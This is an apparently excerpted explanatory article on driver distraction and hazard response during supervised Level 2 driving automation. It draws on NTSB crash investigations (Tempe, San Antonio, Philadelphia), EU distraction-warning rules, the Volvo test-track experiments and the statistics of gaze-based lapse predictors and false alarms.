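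Performance can get worse over time even when people are still trying to watch the road. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pressed a button whenever a stopped vehicle blocked their lane. Their performance held steady in manual driving, but with partial automation they raised more false alarms over time and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. A warning about looking away from the road might not help a driver in this state much.

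Automation seems to change where people look before they have had time to get bored. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, glances downwards and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. These changes came too soon to be caused by boredom, but automation may not be the only cause, since some drivers may switch it on because they want to look at something else.

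How much a look at a phone or other irrelevant object matters depends largely on how long the supervisor has to respond. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with input required only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He returned his attention to the task regularly enough to help when the automation required input. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

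That strategy would not be safe in the street, where the driver has only about a second to spare and can't choose when a pedestrian steps out. Researchers could measure how much harm the looks themselves do by randomly giving some drivers a message to read just before the automation fails, then comparing their responses with those of equally bored drivers who got no message.

### How investigators interpreted the operator's gaze in Tempe

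Crash investigators can sometimes establish whether the crash would have been avoided if the operator had not looked away. For the 2018 crash in Tempe, they first had to determine what the safety operator had been looking at (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, but her phone was out of its view. She told investigators she had been looking at the tablet that Uber had mounted on the dashboard. Looking at it would have been legitimate, because operators used the tablet to record unusual events.

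The tablet's records contradicted her. She had not touched it for the last 19 minutes, and it had shown nothing that needed a response. Records from a video service showed that her account had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covered the whole trip. The direction of her gaze would not have settled the matter alone, but it made a strong case when combined with the streaming records, which could not show when she was looking at the screen.

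The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when she was entering the lane next to the car's. Drivers seldom look outside their own lane in a bend, so even an attentive operator might not have seen her earlier.

This estimate seems cautious. At 44 mph, with the braking that police measured at the site, the car needed about 21 m to stop. It covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds at full speed, so an operator had to brake fully at least 1.1 seconds before the expected impact to stop in time. The actual operator looked up with about 1 second left and still had to recognise the danger and move her foot. That was too late to stop, so her last look down probably caused her failure to avoid the crash, whatever part boredom played in making her look down.

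The investigation also showed that video can understate how early a driver could have seen something. The pedestrian appears in the forward-facing camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. But when police repeated the approach at night, the officer driving could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m) before the impact point. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably have seen the pedestrian later. Still, an analyst who relied on the recording would have concluded that even an attentive operator had almost no time to react.

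### "Attentive" until the moment of impact

Unlike Uber's test car, the cars in two fatal crashes in early 2024 had a system to detect inattention. Both were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in its hands-free mode. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the driver monitoring system, which divided the places where a driver might look into zones and counted only the windscreen as attentive. If the driver looked elsewhere for more than 5 continuous seconds, the system gave a warning. If he still didn't look back, it gave stronger warnings and eventually braked. A 0.2-second look at the windscreen reset the timer.

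In San Antonio, one of these cars, a Ford, hit a stationary car on a motorway at 74.7 mph, killing the other driver. The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver's gaze alternating between the windscreen and the central display in the last 5 seconds before the crash. He was probably following directions to a charging station on the display. His looks at it lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds each, while his three looks ahead totalled no more than 0.4 seconds.

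These 5 seconds closely resemble the invented record above. His road-centre share was at most 8%, and a 2-second attention buffer would have been empty at least 2 seconds before impact, even if it had been full when the recording began. Ford's system gave no warning. Its timer never exceeded 1.6 seconds, and separate variables that estimated distraction from the pattern of looks over time classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

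The direction of his head would not have helped either. A picture taken 2 seconds before impact shows him sitting upright and facing forward, with his head turned slightly to the right.

The automation was unlikely to make up for his inattention. Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it was concerned about sudden braking for false detections. The automatic emergency brake didn't activate either. A driver ahead had just swerved around the stationary car, which an attentive driver could have noticed. The NTSB gave the BlueCruise driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause.

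In the second crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph through a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The monitoring system couldn't distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in her line of sight to the road, so she could have used her phone without getting a warning, and the gaze record would have shown her eyes on the road.

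The two failures need different remedies. Counting repeated short looks would have identified the San Antonio driver as distracted, but it would not catch a driver looking at a phone held in line with the road. For that, the system would have to recognise the phone itself or detect that the driver's eyes are focused on something close. The NTSB recommended that Ford address both problems in its system.

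### Distraction-warning rules

European law now requires every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the requirement has applied to new models since July 2024, and it was extended to all new cars in July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) divide the driver's surroundings into three areas:

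| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | The roof, and anything in the car more than 55 degrees to the left or right |
| 2 | The windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them |
| 3 | Anything more than 30 degrees below eye level that isn't in Area 1 or 2 |

Only looks at Area 3 have to trigger a warning. The system must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. It may take another 1.5 seconds when conditions make the eyes harder to track. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

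In the running example, the phone in the centre console is probably in Area 3, while the billboard is in Area 2, so the driver could read the billboard for 10 seconds without a warning. Carmakers may extend Area 3 and add other warnings, but the minimum rule treats every look through the windows as acceptable. This is crude, but it doesn't require cameras to distinguish a billboard from the pedestrian in front of it, which few could do reliably.

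In the Tempe crash, the 3.5-second limit would have triggered a warning about 2.5 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the operator would have had to look up and brake within about 1.4 seconds, which is very little time for someone watching a television show. Ford's 5-second limit would have triggered the warning about 1 second before impact, when she was looking up anyway. Warnings earlier in the trip might have helped more, since she had looked down for up to 6.9 seconds at a time in the last three minutes before the crash.

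The European rule would not have helped in San Antonio, because each of the driver's looks lasted less than half of the rule's 3.5 seconds. The European Commission says that a brief look out of Area 3 and back must not reset the timer, but carmakers decide what counts as brief, with a minimum of 0.05 seconds. A carmaker could therefore let a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer, as Ford did.

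Carmakers may also turn this system off while Level 2 automation is active if the automation has its own suitable driver monitoring. UN Regulation 171, which covers this automation, allows up to 5 seconds of looking away before the car must prompt the driver to look back. At motorway speed, a driver can therefore look at his lap for longer before the first warning when the car is steering than when he is. This gives a distracted driver less time to respond when the automation fails, though one can defend it on the grounds that the car is handling most of the driving.

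In March 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules considered a proposal for an international distraction-warning regulation based on the European one (UNECE, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). If the international regulation keeps the European triggers, it will also miss drivers who alternate between short looks at a screen and even shorter looks at the road.

Since 2023, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, has tested for this pattern, defined as repeated short looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. A driver who looked away as much as the one in San Antonio would reach that total in about 11 seconds. A warning can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, as attention reminders did in test-track experiments with Volvo cars, but it can't ensure that the driver responds to what is there.

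## Why supervisors miss hazards they are looking at

In the Volvo experiments, some drivers watched the road ahead, as driver monitoring systems are meant to ensure, and still let the car hit an obstacle in plain view. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes how 106 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track. After 30 minutes, an obstacle appeared in the lane. In the two experiments in which the car did not respond to it, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it, and the researchers report that these drivers were looking at it.

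### The test-track experiments

The test car followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The obstacle was a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag. Drivers could see it briefly 11 to 14 seconds before reaching it, until the car in front hid it again. The car in front swerved around the obstacle when the test car was about 3 seconds and 60 m away from it. A driver braking at 7 m/s² would have needed 27 m to stop, which left 1.7 seconds to start braking. Most drivers who avoided the obstacle steered around it instead.

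| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Preparation | Told that the car could drive itself for the whole trip, but asked to supervise | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | 30-minute class that covered obstacles the car would not detect |
| Reminder to look at the road | None | After a 3.4-second look away, or 12 seconds of looking mostly away | After a 3.4-second look away, or 17 seconds of looking mostly away |
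| Obstacle | Balloon car | Garbage bag | Either |
| Car braked by itself | Yes | No | No |
| Crashes | 0 | 5 | 16 |

Without reminders, drivers supervised badly. Eleven of the 30 drivers in Experiment 1 looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds. In Experiment 2, where looking away for 7 seconds triggered a stronger warning and made the car slow down gently, nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, the road-centre share averaged 93% in Experiments 2 and 3, against 76% in Experiment 1. The instructions had also changed, so the reminders may not explain all of the improvement, but drivers were clearly looking where they should.

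The five drivers who crashed in Experiment 2 looked at the road throughout the last 5 seconds. None of them had a hand on the wheel during that time, while the other 11 drivers all took hold of it. The five later rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the others. One of the five had been about to steer but thought the car would do it.

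Fifteen minutes earlier, these drivers had seen the car drift into the next lane, and six of the 16 had not intervened. The car eventually steered back by itself if the driver did nothing, so some of them may have learned from this that the car corrects its own errors.

### What the 28% can and can't establish

Victor and colleagues judged from video whether drivers were looking along the car's path, rather than using an eye tracker to identify fixations on the obstacle. This makes little difference in the last 3 seconds, because the obstacle was straight ahead, but it matters more for the earlier, distant view. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it first came into view. A bag half a metre wide spans only 0.14 degrees at 200 m, so it would have been easy to miss.

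In Experiment 3, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away from the road at some point in the last 5 seconds. But in the final 2 seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout.

The setting probably made people more willing to do nothing. All the participants worked for Volvo, though not on automation, and may have trusted its cars more than most people do. Researchers sat in the back, one of them as a safety driver. Some participants said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in Experiment 2 said they had actively decided not to intervene. But ordinary owners can build up trust over months of trouble-free driving, and few take a class on what the car can't detect. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often this would happen on the road. The crashes do show that watching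 the road and being explicitly warned about the car's limits are not enough for everyone.

### Surprise at the same time, action later

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos of the 76 drivers. They timed each driver's first visible sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck, and when the driver took hold of the wheel and steered. The table gives the median times before the car reached the obstacle. It leaves out four drivers with moderate trust, none of whom crashed.

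| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 seconds before | 7.6 seconds before |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 seconds before | 1.2 seconds before |
| Steering | 1.9 seconds before | 1.1 seconds before |
| Crashed | 0 | 21 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, so the delay came mostly between noticing something and acting on it. Late noticing may still have contributed. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

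The drivers rated their trust after the event, which weakens the case that trust caused the crashes. Someone who has just let a car hit an obstacle has an obvious reason to say they trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe the link between trust and crashing as an association.

Experiment 3 also tested whether it helps to keep drivers' hands on the wheel. Half of the drivers got a message when they let go for more than 5 seconds, and a sound as well after 10. Nine of these 30 drivers crashed, seven of them while holding the wheel, compared with seven of the 30 who could drive hands-free. The hands-on group also steered slightly later, at a median of 1.3 seconds before the obstacle instead of 1.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, and groups of 30 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Holding the wheel might also help more in other situations, such as when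 the car steers wrongly, and it makes a phone harder to use.

### Looking as early but responding later

Unlike the Volvo experiments, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared supervising with ordinary driving. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people wearing eye-tracking glasses each made four nine-minute trips through a town at 30 mph. They drove manually on two trips and supervised hands-free Level 2 automation on the other two. On each trip, they met three hazards that required action: a pedestrian crossing from the left, another crossing from the right, and an oncoming car turning across their path. In three similar events, the pedestrian or car stopped in time. The researchers told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard.

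For the three hazards that required action, the time to the first fixation did not differ significantly between manual driving and automation. Responses, however, came later under automation. The times below are relative to the moment when the hazard materialised, such as when the pedestrian stepped into the road:

| Hazard | Manual driving | Level 2 automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 seconds before | 0.39 seconds after | 0.97 seconds |
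| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 1.05 seconds |

In the running example, the driver has 15 m to spare if the pedestrian steps out 50 m ahead. At 50 km/h, a further delay of 0.97 seconds uses up 13.5 m of that, even if he looks at her as early as any manual driver would.

The fixation times were not very precise. At night, manual drivers could have looked at the left pedestrian as much as about 0.6 seconds earlier than supervisors did, but even that would explain only part of the delay. Two features of the experiment may explain some of the rest. The researchers had told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, so some may have waited until they were sure they had to intervene. Any steering movement of more than 2 degrees also counted as a response, so some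 of the manual drivers' responses may have been routine steering corrections.

Supervisors also have more reason to wait than manual drivers do. Manual drivers were more likely to brake or steer, even for the pedestrians who stopped at the kerb. A manual driver can slow down for someone who might step out with almost no effort, whereas a supervisor has to switch the automation off to do it. A supervisor who waits may therefore have seen the pedestrian and decided that there was no need to act yet. In this experiment, however, waiting left little time to react, because the left pedestrian was only 2 seconds away when she stepped out.

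Drivers may look at a hazard and respond late or not at all for several reasons.

### Inattentional blindness

People who are concentrating on a demanding task can miss a large, fully visible, unexpected object. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the classic demonstrations, in which people judge the lengths of lines or count basketball passes and fail to notice a new shape or a person in a gorilla suit. Mumaw and Billman report that almost half of the viewers in the gorilla experiment missed the unexpected event.

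Strayer and colleagues had participants drive a simulator with or without a phone conversation, an experiment that Jalal Eddine and colleagues used as the model for their billboard study. Participants were equally likely to fixate on roadside billboards in both conditions, but those who had been talking recognised fewer of the billboards afterwards. Eye tracking alone would not have shown that the conversation affected what drivers took in.

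An experiment with CCTV operators, *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, makes it less likely that results like the billboard one occur because people notice things and then forget them. The operators said aloud what they saw as they watched, then answered a questionnaire. They reported more of the unexpected events in the questionnaire than in their commentary, which is the opposite of what forgetting would produce. Both experienced operators and novices missed events.

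The operators missed fewer events when the events were relevant to their monitoring task. A pedestrian is highly relevant to a driver, so the gorilla figure probably overstates how often drivers are blind to pedestrians. But people can miss relevant things too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard in a simulated traffic stop. Those figures alone don't establish that they were looking at the gun. Mumaw and Billman cite a clearer case of a deliberate check failing, the crash of Spanair flight 5022. The crew visually checked that the flaps were set for take-off and failed to see that they were not.

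Level 2 automation makes driving less demanding, so the driving task itself is unlikely to cause this kind of blindness. A phone call during an automated drive still could, even a hands-free call that leaves the driver's eyes on the road.

### Mind wandering

A driver's mind can also wander without any competing task. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving* reports mind-wandering rates of 49% among risky drivers and 36% among safe ones during a one-hour simulator drive through urban and suburban streets.

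If people's minds wander for a third to a half of a drive, most episodes must be harmless, because most drives end without incident, but some probably are not. *The distracted mind on the wheel* links a general tendency to mind wandering with responsibility for road crashes. This is a correlation between people, who may differ in other ways that affect their driving.

People have some control over when their minds wander. Mumaw and Billman describe a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' thoughts drifted while they monitored their instruments, but the pilots seemed able to suppress this when they anticipated a short, important period. This ability helps a driver supervising an autonomous car much less than it helps a pilot who knows when the descent will begin, because the driver gets no warning before the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

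### Wrong expectations about the automation

A driver can also see the obstacle and conclude that the car will deal with it. Victor and colleagues consider this the main explanation for the crashes in their study. They argue that the drivers were paying attention but were wrong about what the car would do.

Comparing two kinds of cruise control better isolates the effect of expectations. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed, while adaptive cruise control also slows down for the car ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning. Drivers using the adaptive system braked later than drivers using the ordinary one. Both systems let drivers take their foot off the accelerator, so the delay is more likely due to drivers' expectations of the car than to the position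 of their feet.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge the need to brake partly from how fast an object grows in their view, and that those who expect the car to brake tolerate faster growth before acting. For an object of width w at distance d, approached at speed v, the growth rate is approximately:

growth rate = w × v / d²

In the Volvo experiments, a car 1.8 m wide would grow in the driver's view by about 0.6 degrees per second at 60 m and 2.2 degrees per second at 30 m. A driver who waits for the higher rate before acting starts 1.5 seconds later than one who acts at the lower rate, and has only 30 m left when stopping takes 27 m. Trusting the car to brake can therefore turn an easy stop into a near miss or a crash, even if the driver never looks away.

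Instructions may do little to correct such expectations. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, trained 96 drivers to expect either more or less of a car's automated steering, regardless of how well it steered. Drivers with high expectations took their hands off the wheel more on public roads. On the test track, however, the training did not affect how fast drivers responded when the car left its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead. The training concerned steering, so it did not directly test whether drivers expected the car to brake. Several drivers in every training group relied on the adaptive cruise control to brake for the slow vehicle. This was less clearly a mistake than in the Volvo experiments, because adaptive cruise control is designed to slow down for vehicles ahead.

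Victor and colleagues suspect that half an hour of faultless automated driving can override what people learned in a class. If so, better automation will make the problem worse, because each uneventful trip gives people more reason to trust the car.

Experts can make similar mistakes. In the Boeing 747 study that Mumaw and Billman describe, many pilots whose planes failed to descend expressed surprise. The nine who had fixated on the wrong mode and done nothing may not have registered which mode the display showed, which would be a lapse of attention. Or they may have read it correctly without knowing that it would prevent the descent, which would be a gap in knowledge. Because the fixations would be the same in both cases, the researchers also questioned pilots about how each mode behaves. More training on the modes would help only the pilots who didn't know how the modes behave.

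### Lost readiness to act

Some drivers notice the hazard, know that the car will not respond, and still act late or clumsily. When people steer, they continually use what they see to guide their hands. They stop doing this when the car steers itself, although Mole and colleagues found that their gaze stays much the same.

Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid obstacles, either while steering themselves or after taking over from automatic steering. Drivers steered less stably and came closer to a collision after taking over, even though they looked further ahead more often with automatic steering, which should have helped.

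The evidence on whether holding the wheel preserves readiness is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers with their hands on the wheel responded faster to silent failures than those driving hands-free, but Pipkorn and colleagues found no such benefit. The type of failure may matter, or resting a hand on the wheel may preserve readiness less than steering does.

Lee and colleagues offer both wrong expectations and lost readiness as explanations for the delays they found, but their data can't separate the two. An experiment could separate them by sometimes playing a tone as a signal to brake at once. If drivers using automation were also slow to brake at the tone, lost readiness would be the more likely cause. If they braked quickly at the tone but still late for pedestrians, wrong expectations would be more likely.

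### What shows up in gaze

Some of these states affect how drivers look around, even if they don't affect whether drivers look at a particular hazard. The usual measure is gaze dispersion, the spread of gaze directions over a period, often calculated as the standard deviation of the horizontal gaze angle. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite studies in which drivers looked less towards the periphery as a mental task became harder, and made fewer glances to check for pedestrians at crossings. Narrow scanning could therefore indicate that a driver is absorbed in a phone call while facing the road.

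*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that hands-free Level 2 driving increases gaze dispersion and reduces looks at the road centre. Deep conversation narrows gaze, so the two effects might cancel out and leave a distracted supervisor with the same dispersion as an attentive manual driver. To detect the narrowing, a system would have to compare the supervisor's scanning with their usual scanning under automation on a similar road.

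Mind wandering may change pupil size and eye movements, and *The distracted mind on the wheel* suggests that in-car eye trackers could use these changes to warn drivers. Pupils also respond to light, which varies constantly on a real road. Wrong expectations are harder to detect, because a driver waiting for the car to brake is likely to watch the obstacle. Such expectations may affect how people supervise over a longer period, and Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, later built an algorithm on the Volvo data to predict who would crash. Lost readiness is more likely to show in the position of the hands and feet than in the eyes.

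An earlier Leeds experiment related gaze to crashes second by second. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) had 75 people supervise Level 2 automation on a simulated motorway. The researchers obscured some drivers' view with light or heavy fog and gave some drivers another task. The fog and tasks then stopped, and an alert warned drivers that the automation was uncertain. In the critical events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later, with a collision 3 seconds away. Nineteen drivers crashed the first time this happened.

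Drivers who crashed looked around at first, with about half of their fixations on the road centre in the first two seconds. For the other drivers, the share was 71% in the first second and 84% in the second. In the third second, just before the car ahead braked, the share rose to 97% for the drivers who crashed and stayed high for two more seconds, while the other drivers were at 71% in that third second. The groups' averages over all six seconds did not differ significantly.

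When the car ahead began to brake, a monitoring system that judged drivers by road-centre share would have rated those about to crash as the more attentive group. Louw and colleagues suggest that these drivers were either surprised or trusted the automation too much. The fog may also explain part of the pattern. Seven of the 19 crashes involved drivers who had no other task but whose view the fog had completely blocked, and blocking the view also made drivers look less at the road centre in the first second. The difference in the third second is weak evidence because it was one of six comparisons and only moderately significant.

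When the car ahead braked hard again later in the drive, only four drivers crashed. Experiencing one failure that the car did not correct seems to have prepared drivers better than the Volvo class did, although by then they had also had more practice with the alert.

### Why looking still matters

Supervisors still need to watch the road, which Victor and colleagues consider necessary but not sufficient for avoiding a crash. Mumaw and Billman similarly think that a pilot who never fixates on an indicator is unlikely to know what it shows, though peripheral vision sometimes helps.

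The Volvo data support them. In Experiment 3, six of the nine drivers who looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds crashed, compared with ten of the 51 who kept their eyes on the road.

| In the last 5 seconds | Crashed | Did not crash | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked away | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Kept looking at the road | 10 | 41 | 20% |

The numbers are small, and drivers who trusted the car too much may have been more likely both to look away and to leave the braking to it. But drivers can identify many hazards only by looking at them. A half-metre-wide bag 60 m away spans about half a degree, far too little for a driver reading a phone to identify with peripheral vision. Correct expectations about her car could not have helped the operator in Tempe prevent the crash, because she looked up too late to use them.

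Looking away from a hazard is therefore better evidence of danger than looking at it is of safety. In Experiment 3, an alarm that sounded whenever a driver looked away in the last 5 seconds would have gone off falsely only three times, but it would not have sounded before ten of the 16 crashes.

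## Testing a lapse predictor and deciding what it should trigger

Tivesten and colleagues used each Volvo driver's behaviour over the whole drive, rather than the last few seconds before the obstacle, and report that their algorithm was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. Before a carmaker lets such an algorithm sound an alarm or take control of the car, it needs to know how often the algorithm will be wrong about drivers whose data were not used to develop it.

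### A fair test

Suppose a carmaker wants to predict whether the driver in the running example will fail to brake for the pedestrian. A fair test would go like this:

1. Define the outcome before looking at the data. Here, the driver fails if he hasn't started to brake within 2.6 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out.
2. Decide which gaze data the predictor may use, such as the 30 seconds that end 2 seconds before she steps out.
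3. Fit the predictor, including all its thresholds, to one group of drivers.
4. Fit a second predictor to the same drivers without any gaze data.
5. Run both on drivers who played no part in steps 3 and 4.
6. Report hits, false alarms and calibration, with the uncertainty of each.

The 2-second gap in step 2 is the lead time. Without it, the data might include the driver's reaction to the pedestrian, and the program could be detecting a response that has already begun. The prediction would also come too late for most purposes, because the driver in this example has only 1.1 seconds to spare.

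Step 4 matters because a predictor can do well without any gaze data, and a gaze predictor that can't beat such a model adds nothing to it, however accurate it looks on its own. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) fitted models to 753 simulated takeovers, in which the driver had to resume control. The strongest influences were how much time the driver had, how dense the traffic was and whether the driver had taken over before. The models then accurately predicted crash probability in 729 takeovers from five other experiments, mostly by unrelated researchers. Few gaze predictors have passed such a demanding test.

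In step 5, researchers have to put all of a driver's data in either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring ten-second windows from one drive are nearly identical, so if they are split between the two sets, a program can score well by identifying the driver and using his tendency to lapse in the training data.

A program is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often lapses occur. For example, about 10% of the windows it gives a 10% risk should contain a lapse. A program that is well calibrated in an experiment won't stay well calibrated on the road if lapses are rarer there. Suppose half of the training windows contain a lapse and the program gives a new window an 80% risk. The evidence in that window has multiplied the odds of a lapse by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If only 1 in 1,000 windows on the road contains a lapse, the same evidence implies a risk of about 0.4%.

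The uncertainty in the test results depends mainly on the number of drivers and lapses. Ten thousand windows from 20 drivers provide only 20 examples of how people differ. A predictor that catches all 20 lapses in a test could plausibly miss up to 14% of lapses in the long run.

### The Automation Expectation Mismatch algorithm

Tivesten and colleagues used data from 54 participants in the Volvo experiments. Three behaviours before the obstacle appeared were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking little at the path ahead, keeping the gaze highly concentrated on the road centre, and responding slowly to reminders to look at the road. Their best algorithm combined all three.

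A patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), gives example thresholds for the same three measures and each rule's accuracy in field tests. It doesn't state the number of drivers, but its percentages fit 54 drivers of whom 21 crashed, so they probably come from the same data. The counts below are based on that assumption.

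| Rule | A driver is at risk if | Caught, of 21 who crashed | False alarms, of 33 who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little looking ahead | Windows of 4 seconds with less than 30% of the time on the road ahead make up over 3% of the drive | 12 | 3 |
| Slow responses | The average response to a reminder takes over 0.9 seconds | 7 | 0 |
| Concentrated gaze | Windows of 60 seconds with more than 92% of the time on the road ahead make up over 38% of the drive | 5 | 1 |
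| Any of the three | | 20 | 4 |

The two gaze rules require the driver to exceed the limit both in the last 6 minutes and in the last 30. The combined rule classified 49 of the 54 drivers correctly, or 91%, whereas predicting that nobody would crash would have been correct for 61%. The 96.7% that the application reports as "specificity" is the share of drivers predicted to be safe who did not crash. Specificity usually means the share of drivers who did not crash whom the rule predicted to be safe, which was 88%.

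These figures are impressive, but neither the study's abstract nor the patent application mentions a test on drivers whose data weren't used to develop the rules. The rules contain at least nine adjustable numbers, such as the 30% and the 0.9 seconds, and there were only 21 crashes to fit them to, so some combination is likely to fit partly by luck. Even without that problem, 20 out of 21 is compatible with a true hit rate from about 77% to 99%, and 29 out of 33 with a specificity from about 73% to 95%. All of the drivers also worked for Volvo and met the same kind of obstacle on the same track. The algorithm is a promising hypothesis, and the next step is to test it on new people with its thresholds fixed.

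It also predicts which drivers will crash, but not when. The patterns build up over many minutes, which gives plenty of lead time, but they can't show which obstacle a driver has missed.

### Why more looking isn't always safer

In one of the three patterns, some drivers who crashed had looked too little at the road, while in another, drivers had looked at it almost without a break. A score that simply rises with road-centre share can't identify both.

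Suppose ten drivers crash and ten don't. Of those who crash, five have a road-centre share of 60% and five have 98%. The other ten all have 79%. Both groups average 79%, so comparing averages would show no relationship between looking and crashing. A rule that flags everyone below 70% would catch half of the crashes, as would one that flags everyone above 90%. A predictor needs both limits to catch all ten without flagging the drivers who don't crash.

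A driver who stares ahead for half of a 30-minute drive and reads his phone in bursts totaling a minute or two during the rest would break both gaze limits, although his average share might look ordinary.

The two patterns probably also need different remedies, since a reminder to look at the road won't help a driver who is already staring at it. For drivers with wrong expectations, the patent application suggests letting the car wander more within its lane so that it seems less capable. This could backfire if drivers conclude that the car corrects its own errors, as some drivers in the second Volvo experiment may have done.

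### When nearly every alarm is false

In the Volvo data, well over a third of the 54 drivers crashed. Lapses that matter are far rarer in ordinary supervision, so a predictor with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms among its alarms.

Suppose a program judges every ten-second window and 1 window in 1,000 contains such a lapse. The program has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects 90% of the lapses, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it stays silent in 95% of the other windows. In 100,000 windows, or about 278 hours of driving, it would perform as follows:

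| | Lapse | No lapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. The driver would get about 18 false alarms an hour and one correct alarm every three hours. A program that never sounded an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 95% for this one, so overall accuracy is useless here.

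For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 99.91%. Requiring two flagged windows in a row before triggering an alarm would raise the share of correct alarms. If the errors were independent and each lapse lasted for both windows, 24% of the alarms would be correct. But errors in gaze data tend to persist. If a driver's sunglasses disrupt tracking in one window, they will probably disrupt it in the next, so the real gain would be smaller, and waiting for the second window would also reduce the lead time.

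The Volvo algorithm would have the same problem. If 1 driver in 100 would let the car hit an obstacle, and the combined rule kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, only about 7% of the drivers it flagged would let the car hit one.

Information about the road helps more than waiting does. Suppose the program judges only moments when a pedestrian is close to the car's path, and drivers have missed the pedestrian in 1 of 20 such moments. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 49% of the alarms would be correct. But like any rule that relies on the car's sensors, this method fails when the car hasn't detected the pedestrian.

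### How sure a system should be before it acts

Whether an alarm that is usually wrong is acceptable depends on what it triggers. If a needless action does harm H and a correct one brings benefit B, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a lapse exceeds:

H / (H + B)

The ratios in this table are invented:

| Action | Harm if the driver was attentive | Benefit relative to harm | Probability needed |
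|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet reminder | Slight annoyance | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| Alert about an unseen hazard | Startles the driver or draws his eyes from something else | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| Automatic backup control | Takes the steering from someone who is using it | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Stopping the car | May leave a stationary car in traffic | 1 to 1 | 50% |

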